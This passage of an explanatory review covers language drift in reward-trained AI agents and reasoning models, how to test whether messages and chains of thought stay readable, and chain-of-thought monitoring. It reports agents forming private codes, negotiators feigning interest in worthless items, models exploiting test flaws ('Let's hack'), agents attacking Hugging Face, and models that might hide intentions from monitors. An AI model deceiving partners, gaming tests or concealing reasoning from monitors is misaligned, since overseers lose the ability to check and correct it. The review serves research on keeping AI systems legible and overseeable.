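| Shared points, after training | 12.1 | 11.6 | 91.0% | 64.0% |

The trained models could make themselves understood. Almost all of the improvement came from reaching valid deals. Among the original-game negotiations with people that ended in a deal, models from later rounds of training scored no better than those from earlier rounds. The messages also became more accurate. GPT-4 checked them for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals and departures from what the players had agreed. The proportion of messages with these errors fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to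 4% in the shared one.

Conversations became shorter and used fewer distinct words in the original game, but became much longer in the shared game, perhaps because partners who share their points benefit from telling each other everything. People sometimes didn't read the longest messages in full and then failed to reach a deal. A copy of the model doesn't have this problem, so the reward did little to keep messages short, as in the translation game.

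The models also seem to have adapted too closely to their copies. In the shared game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and was falling before the tenth round. By then, the model still reached deals with its copy 91% of the time, but with people only 64% of the time. Since the best possible average is 15, it should have averaged at most about 9.6 with people. Some of those failures were the human players' own mistakes. In a further run of the original game, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on negotiations generated by GPT-4. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score with a copy barely moved (5.8 to 5.6), so a developer who watched only the self-play score would have missed the drop. Chance may explain part of it, because the human games were spread across many versions of the model.

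Liao and colleagues suggest that the English may not have decayed because ten rounds were too few, because better language models resist drift, or because a model trained on many people's writing behaves like a population of partners. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, and its learning rule also differed from the 2017 one.

### A private convention under strict competition

At the end of a game, each player privately submits the list of items it is to receive. In the version with λ = −1, the model learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead.

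Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that A gets the books and B gets the rest. A should then submit three books, and B should submit two hats and a ball. If each player submits the other's share instead, the two lists still add up to the pool, so the game accepts the deal. But if B is a person who follows the rules and A still submits B's share, both players submit two hats and a ball, the lists don't add up to the pool, and the deal fails.

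Liao and colleagues found that this model failed to reach agreement in about 95% of preliminary games with people. It did not improve against GPT-4 either. As expected from the relabelling argument, the agents had found another code that works for two identical players, even though they started from a large pretrained model. Such a code can consist of normal English, so a reader looking for broken sentences could miss it.

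Liao and colleagues blame the shortage of successful games. Strict competition produced few valid deals, so few games passed the filter, and the accidental successes among them included inverted submissions. They conclude that for this training to work, the model must already succeed fairly often by the intended route before training starts. A developer can check this in advance, and can also pair each new version with a different model to see whether its successes depend on playing with a copy of itself.

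### Reward training since 2025

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used REINFORCE to train models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small negotiation game. At each turn it wrote its reasoning and then an action, and only the action was shown to the opponent. In all three games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players had little reason to develop a shared code.

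Training damaged the model's reasoning unless the researchers kept a separate average score for each game and role and subtracted it from each result. Suppose the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2. A win worth 1 then reinforces the first player's words with a weight of 0.8 and the second player's with a weight of 1.2, which allows for the advantage of moving first. Without this correction, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing after 100 or 200 steps (the paper gives both figures). The model ended up writing little more than its move, such as "bet", and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%.

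Losing the chain of thought is a different failure from drift, because no words remain whose meaning could change. GPT-4.1 could sort the surviving reasoning into recognisable patterns, such as working through cases, and the examples Liu and colleagues print are in ordinary English. This is weak evidence that the reasoning remained readable, because their main results concern text length and answer accuracy.

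In the same study, a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than under self-play, apparently because it had learned to exploit that one opponent. Freezing the partner to protect the language may therefore slow progress in a competitive game.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a price negotiator with 30 billion parameters. It began with naive bargaining, moved to aggressive opening prices, went through a period of deadlock, and finally learned to persuade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a method similar to the 2017 one. Models of 8 and 14 billion parameters first imitate recorded negotiations, then earn reward against a fixed opponent.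 But the recordings came from self-play between models, so even perfect imitation would preserve only a model's English. Both papers emphasise bargaining performance, which doesn't show whether the wording changed.

### Conversations without training

Agents can sound repetitive when they talk to each other, even without reward training. For *CORE*, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 5,760 conversations between eight open models whose parameters never changed. They prompted each pair to solve a puzzle together, to outwit each other in a negotiation, or just to chat. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and drops when conversations fall into a few types or repeat the same phrases or ideas. The score averaged 0.25 for chat, 0.16 for puzzles and 0.15 for negotiation.

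People also have less to talk about in a puzzle or a negotiation, so much of this difference may come from the topic. None of it is language drift, because no parameters changed. But when a trained negotiator seems repetitive, comparing it with the untrained model under the same prompt can help show whether training is the cause.

Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts to make models compress text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use. Clearing the conversation history helps to distinguish a convention that arises from prompting from one learned through reward. The agents lose the first kind because it depends on the text of the conversation, while the second is stored in the parameters and can reappear in the next conversation.

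### Three theorems about reasoning alone

In their preprint of 2 October 2026, Sullivan and Koller ask whether reward can also change the language of a model that reasons alone, rather than with a second player as in self-play. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. The chain of thought is not rewarded directly.

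They define language drift as

drift = average over questions of KL(human text ‖ model's text)

where the text includes both the reasoning and the answer. The measure is large when the model gives very little probability to things people would write. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has the full distribution of human text, but it is precise enough for proofs.

Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof constructs a model that responds to each question with the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing a growing proportion of this model into the original never lowers the reward. When the original's share falls to one in a million, all other reasoning has about a millionth of its former probability, which adds about 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million) to the drift. That share can keep shrinking, so the reward allows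 unlimited drift, but the proof doesn't show that training would produce it.

The second theorem puts an upper limit on drift in supervised training on a fixed dataset. As long as the training loss never rises above its starting value, the model has to keep giving some probability to the text in the dataset. Sullivan and Koller assume that this text overlaps with everything people might write, so the model can't drift past the limit. That limit can be very high, and they accept that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular RLVR run. The theorem doesn't cover the GPT-3.5 negotiators, whose training generated a new dataset in every round.

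According to the third theorem, for any limit on drift, a looser limit permits a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that constraining language drift always harms performance, and that developers who want to advance the state of the art with RLVR must accept more drift.

### Why better answers need not mean unreadable reasoning

That conclusion depends on what the definition counts as drift. A model earns the highest possible reward by always giving the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so this model assigns zero probability to some of what people write. Its drift is therefore infinite, however its reasoning is written.

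Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time. A model reproduces their correct solutions word for word, in the same proportions, and reproduces their wrong solutions with a total probability of ε. Its drift is

0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ (1 − ε)) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ ε)

When the model's error rate ε is 10%, the same as people's, the drift is zero. It rises to 0.14 at 1% and 0.60 at 0.01%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Every solution the model writes is still one that a person would have written, but the measure counts the model's growing certainty about the answer as language drift.

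Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that it is still language drift. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept to typical human reasoning would have to follow mistaken reasoning with correct answers, so the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. That holds for a model that keeps the mistakes. But a model could instead write correct reasoning that people seldom produce and can still understand, just as mathematicians can read a new proof even though its text is very improbable.

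The theorem also doesn't show how large the loss is, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, and they haven't tested it experimentally. The proof doesn't establish that some tasks reward unreadable reasoning, though this may be true.

### Guessing the answer from partial reasoning

The experiments in the same preprint test something closer to readability. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems: Llama and Gemma, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen, with 1.5 billion. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, to imitate worked solutions, using five random seeds per method.

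Each chain of thought was cut off at ten points, from the very start to 90% of the way through. At each point, three other small models read the text so far, without the question, and guessed the answer given by the model that wrote it. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. A second test used the other runs of the same model, trained by the same method, as the readers.

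The figures in the table are areas under the curve of the difference between RLVR and imitation, not percentages. A negative figure means RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Most accurate | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Runs from other seeds | Most accurate | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
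| Runs from other seeds | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen already gave the right answer about 61% of the time, counting answers it reached before rambling on to another question, so much of what it learned was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma scored only 8% and 3% by the same count. They had more to learn, and their reasoning drifted. This fits the hypothesis that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour, but with only three models and one dataset, other differences between the models could also explain the drift.

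The drift was also mild. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The RLVR version of Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then reached the right answer of $70. The sentence gives the price of the grooming as the price of the dog, but the arithmetic is still easy to follow.

A reader may also fail to guess the answer for reasons other than drift. If one model restates the facts at length before calculating, cutting its text halfway removes more of the solution. The imitation-trained models had also learned the usual style of GSM8K solutions, which the outside readers may already know. A better test would include complete reasoning and human readers.

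Llama runs with different seeds became harder for one another to follow, as did Gemma runs, while Qwen runs became easier. Sullivan and Koller take the Llama and Gemma results as evidence that each run drifted in its own direction, but the same results could also occur if the text became harder for any reader. Showing that a run has a private style would require comparing how well it follows its own reasoning with how well other runs of the same model follow it.

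### Illegible reasoning in released models

Reports on much larger models describe stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by the research organisation METR. The passage includes the line "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which found unreadable passages in several models' reasoning and reported that removing them considerably harmed performance.

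Part of Jose's evidence was not reproduced when a different company hosted the model. He gave DeepSeek's R1 model 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible its reasoning was. The average score was 4.30, and he reported scores above 7 for 29% of the reasoning chains. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, an undated research note, repeats the test with the same code but the different host. The average fell to about 2.3, and no chain scored above 5. The error rate also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish.

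The original host was probably running the model incorrectly. Jose replied that he found this explanation convincing and that his paper did not support some of its claims. He still thinks that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, which the new test doesn't rule out. The note's author accepts that OpenAI's o3 model writes strangely. Developers who find gibberish in a log should run the same model on another server and compare accuracy before blaming reward training.

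Training can also produce nonsense. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments in which smaller models derived from R1 learned mathematics from reward. In several set-ups, the models reached high accuracy while producing nonsensical tokens, especially when they sampled words at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Lewis and colleagues guarded against this in 2017 by doubling the raw word scores before sampling, which made unlikely words rarer and gave them less chance of earning a reward.

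### The cost of keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tests DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. Adding the reward prevented this, left mathematics scores about the same and made coding scores slightly worse.

How much a language-consistency reward reduces accuracy varies with the language. In *Think Natively* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters became more accurate without such a reward, but answered every question in English, whatever language the user wrote in. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that R1 still mixes languages despite the reward. Restricting its reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Constraining the language can therefore help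 if it steers the model towards one in which it reasons well.

Sullivan and Koller suggest that their third theorem may explain why R1's language reward harmed performance. A simpler explanation is that any extra reward can draw training away from accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also doubt whether mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it. A language reward gives little protection against changes of meaning, because a model that wrote "punk" for "child" would still be writing English.

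### A chain of thought is not a message

A model writes a chain of thought for its own use and then continues from it. A message goes to another agent, which has to act on it. This changes what reward training does to the words:

| | Chain of thought | Message to another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the text | The model that wrote it | A copy, another model or a person |
| What the reader knows already | Everything in the writer's prompt | Only its own information and the conversation |
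| How the reader changes in training | Together with the writer | Together, separately or not at all |
| When obscure wording lowers the reward | When the writer itself can't use it | When the partner misreads it |

A model uses the same parameters to write and read its chain of thought, so every update changes both how it writes and how it reads. Developers can't freeze the reader separately unless they have another model produce the answer from the reasoning. Self-play between identical copies is similar, which may be why the inverted submissions survived. Messages to a frozen model or a person are under much more pressure to stay conventional.

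The model may also leave things out of its reasoning, because it can look back at the question and do part of the work in internal calculations that never appear as words. A negotiator's partner, by contrast, can't see the negotiator's item values and can learn about them only from the negotiator's messages or moves. In both cases, a developer can test whether the words matter by replacing them. When Sullivan and Koller replaced their models' reasoning with reasoning written for other problems, the original answers became much less likely in most runs, so the models were mostly using what they wrote.

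*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* argues that if reasoning within a model already drifts towards private codes, messages between agents face the same pressure. This is plausible for agents that train only with copies of themselves, but it doesn't follow for agents that must succeed with unfamiliar partners, because a private code would reduce their reward.

The distinction between reasoning and messages is less clear when other models read the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* notes that developers use chains of thought to monitor models and to train smaller ones, so weaker models need to be able to follow them. But training doesn't reward the writer for being clear unless the reward depends on the reader's success. And when one model writes both its reasoning and its messages, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' games, habits learned in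 one could spread to the other through the shared parameters. Researchers could check for this by logging the two separately and giving each to readers who took no part in the training.

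## Keeping messages between agents readable to people

A message between agents is readable if a person who took no part in their training can tell from it what the receiver is supposed to know or do. Fluent English isn't enough, since the trained listener learned something from "Mike has a hat" that people didn't. A better test than fluency is to change the reader, the partner or the wording and measure how much the task score drops.

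### Changing the reader, the partner and the wording

To test readability directly, evaluators give a person the recorded messages and everything else the receiver knew, and ask them to do the receiver's job. In a bargaining game, it is better to stop the conversation after an offer, ask the person what the deal would be, and compare their answer with the deal the trained partner records at that point. If the person played the game instead, their points would depend on negotiating skill as well as reading.

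Using a language model as the reader is cheaper than using people, but the model can overestimate or underestimate how well people would understand a message. When Lazaridou and colleagues sent randomly chosen human captions, people found the right scene 81% of the time and the frozen listener found it 72% of the time. The listener's lower score wasn't due to drift, because people had written the captions.

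A model can also understand text that people can't. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes agents that sent each other compressed messages, which people find harder to read. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of the score they had reached with uncompressed messages, and Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 kept 99.7%. An evaluator who used another company's model as the reader could therefore have concluded that the messages were readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) prompts a model to rate how legible a chain of thought is. This method is inexpensive, but evaluators should check a sample of the ratings against human readers.

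Evaluators can also look for private conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. With three runs, they can compare the three sender–receiver pairs that trained together with the six that did not.

For the rewording test, someone rewrites each message without changing its meaning, and the training partner reads the new version. "Mike has a hat" might become "There is a hat on Mike". If the partner has learned to associate the original sentence with darker pictures, the rewording may remove that clue. The rewriter must not see the scene, or they might add helpful details. Using a model to rewrite the messages is risky because it might preserve cues that people would miss.

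In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggest the related check of altering a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. This shows whether the answer depends on the text at all, while rewording tests whether it depends on the text's ordinary meaning.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a sender tells a receiver which of four parcels to load onto a van, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The scores below are invented, and each is based on 400 messages about situations the agents did not see in training.

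| Reader and messages | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 72% | 93% |
| Training partner, messages shuffled between situations | 25% | 26% |
| Training partner, reworded messages | 71% | 76% |
| Person | 78% | 70% |
| Person, reworded messages | 77% | 71% |
| Frozen copy of the original receiver | 72% | 74% |
| Receivers from other training runs | – | 73% |

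Shuffling the messages brings the score down to chance, so the receiver depends on them. If the receiver had still scored 80%, it would have been getting most of its information elsewhere, and the other tests would be weak evidence about the language.

People's success fell by eight points while the training partner's rose by 21. With 400 messages per score, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to six points, so the messages probably became harder for people. The scores don't show whether the cause was broken grammar, a changed word meaning or a missing detail. People still choose the right parcel 70% of the time, so the language hasn't become unreadable. Detecting a smaller change would take far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 74%, evaluators would need about 1,800 judgements before training and another 1,800 after it.

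The frozen copy and the receivers from other runs gained little or nothing from the new messages, so most of the improvement seems limited to this pair. To confirm this, evaluators should check that the other receivers do well with their own senders, since otherwise they may be poor receivers. If the other receivers had scored 90% on these messages, that would have meant the runs had developed similar habits, and only the human test would have revealed the problem.

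Rewording the messages lowers the training partner's performance by 17 points but makes no clear difference to people. The rewritten messages therefore kept what people could use but lost something the partner relied on. The partner might have relied on a private code, or reward training might have left it unable to cope with unfamiliar phrasing. Its mistakes can help distinguish the two. If it repeatedly chooses the heaviest parcel when "please" is removed, "please" has probably become a signal. If its mistakes follow no pattern, trouble with unfamiliar phrasing is more likely.

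If the partner had still scored 93% on the reworded messages, it would probably have been using the words' ordinary meaning. In that case, people might have scored lower because the messages were long or used unfamiliar jargon.

### Ordinary words without their context

People can struggle to understand a message even when its words have kept their meanings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged in July 2026, when many of them attacked Hugging Face. One early message read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". A reader has to know that "PHASEONE" refers to the program the agent was working on, that the number identifies a bug, and that "no consumer" means the rest of the program discards the bug's output.

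Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests they may have shared the necessary context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators found the messages hard to interpret without extensive context. They first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a joint project and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it had become an agent's name. The agents also used "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have. A person can learn such jargon once someone explains it.

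The report doesn't show that training caused this style. METR did not compare the messages with those of an earlier version of the models, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model. The agents also wrote each message as a single string joined by underscores, which may have encouraged clipped wording. When testing whether people can read the messages, evaluators could give half the readers a glossary and the task description. If that restores their scores, the messages were hard to read because readers lacked context, not because the agents used a private code.

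The volume of material was another obstacle. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it and found that the agents' analysis was often unreliable. Many of the exchanges were encoded files rather than sentences. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but opened or ran far fewer. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the models' use of natural language had made the incident easier to understand, but that it was still hard to work out what had happened and why.

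### What readability costs

Keeping models to human language can either help or hurt their task performance. In the original translation game, agents anchored to English translated better into German than agents trained on reward alone. In DeepSeek-R1, a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered coding scores. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. These results can all be true because the theorem concerns the best possible model under each limit, whereas the experiments compare the models that training actually produced.

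Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best possible agents would score 95 if they could use any code and 93 if they had to use readable English. Agents trained without an anchor score 80, and agents trained with one, which keeps their messages readable, score 88. The readable agents score eight points higher, although their best possible score is two points lower. If better training brought both groups to one point below their best possible scores, they would score 94 and 92, and the readable agents would be two points behind.

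The translation agents probably gained because the receiver had already learned to translate English. It could use that skill as long as the sender kept to English, but had to keep adapting when the sender drifted. In the later replication with stronger starting models, no anchored method scored higher in German than reward alone. Those agents may have had less room to improve, though the experiments differed in other ways too. A reasoning model such as R1 has no separate receiver to benefit from conventional language, so a language reward is more likely to reduce accuracy.

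The theorem counts the loss of human mistakes as drift, and it doesn't account for who has to use the messages. An agent that works with people scores lower in real use when they misunderstand it, even if its self-play score keeps rising.

Length is a more definite drawback of readable messages. Compared with ordinary messages, the compressed messages between the Gemini agents used 39% fewer tokens, and those between Gemini and GPT-5.4 used 44% fewer. A developer who pays for millions of messages therefore has a reason to give up readability even when the task score doesn't improve.

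### Readable messages can mislead

The 2017 negotiation agents used plain English to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. Such messages would pass all the reading tests, although they give a false impression of what the agent values.

To test whether messages are truthful, evaluators have to compare them with what the sender knew and did next. In the item-division game, they can count how often an agent claims to need an item that is worth zero points to it. A person who sees only the conversation can't spot these false claims, because the item values are private.

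A message can also be accurate without giving the reason for an agent's action. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), which concerns agents in factories, warns that a readable message doesn't necessarily give a faithful explanation of what produced an action. Suppose a scheduling agent delays an order and mentions machine maintenance. The maintenance may be real, but the agent might have delayed the order anyway because its reward favours short queues. Engineers could test this by removing the maintenance from the agent's input and checking whether it still delays the order.

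### Messages that aren't text

Some agents based on language models exchange internal numbers instead of words. As a model reads, each of its attention layers stores lists of numbers for every token, and the model uses these to write the next token. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls this store the KV cache. If two agents use the same model, one can pass its cache to the other, which then continues as if it had done the earlier computation itself.

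*KVMARK* (2026) describes a system of this kind, LatentMAS, as more accurate than text on mathematics, common-sense and programming tests, with no extra training. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) presents a trained interface that converts one model's cache for use by another. When the receiver had not seen the sender's input, the interface outperformed text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. These tests used only Qwen3 models.

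It is less clear how much of such gains comes from communication. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which the internal channel matched text but never beat it, and an audit that found overall accuracy doesn't show how much a message contributed. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tests this contribution by giving the receiver a mismatched cache, equivalent to shuffling messages between situations. If accuracy doesn't drop, the receiver wasn't using information specific to the correct cache.

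People can't read or reword a cache, so the human tests don't apply. Developers could train a program to translate its numbers into sentences, but fluent sentences could still leave out information, as the nearest-sentence method in LangGround showed.

*HyLaT* (2026) has agents exchange both text and internal vectors, and reports a good balance between efficiency and transparency. But in the second stage of training, the agents learn together to interpret both channels, so the text could stay fluent while the vectors carry the information that decides the outcome. Developers can check for this by replacing the vectors with those from another conversation and leaving the text unchanged. If the score falls sharply, someone reading only the text was missing information the receiver used.

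### Protecting readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that developers should try to keep models' reasoning readable so that automated monitors can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Part of their argument is that information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can return a result to the earlier layers only by writing it as a token and reading it back. On hard tasks, which require a long chain of dependent steps, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text.

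This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could give its tokens entirely different meanings, but they expect current models to use words much as people do because these models learned from human writing. Monitoring has already had some success. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

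More training on outcomes alone could weaken this habit, and Korbak and colleagues cite the drift in Lazaridou and colleagues' game as a reason for concern. New architectures that reason in vectors could remove the need for text. Rewarding the reasoning directly, for example for brevity or style, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Remedies for drift in messages therefore may not work for reasoning. A fluency reward might keep the reasoning readable but make it less useful as evidence.

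Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. If the results worsen during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But the researchers don't want developers to commit unconditionally to preserving reasoning in its present form, because some ways of training it directly might make models substantially safer.

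Korbak and colleagues also warn that finding nothing suspicious through monitoring isn't strong evidence that a model is safe. A model can do part of its reasoning internally and write only the harmless part. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and future models may conceal their intentions if they know that someone is watching. The researchers therefore recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods.
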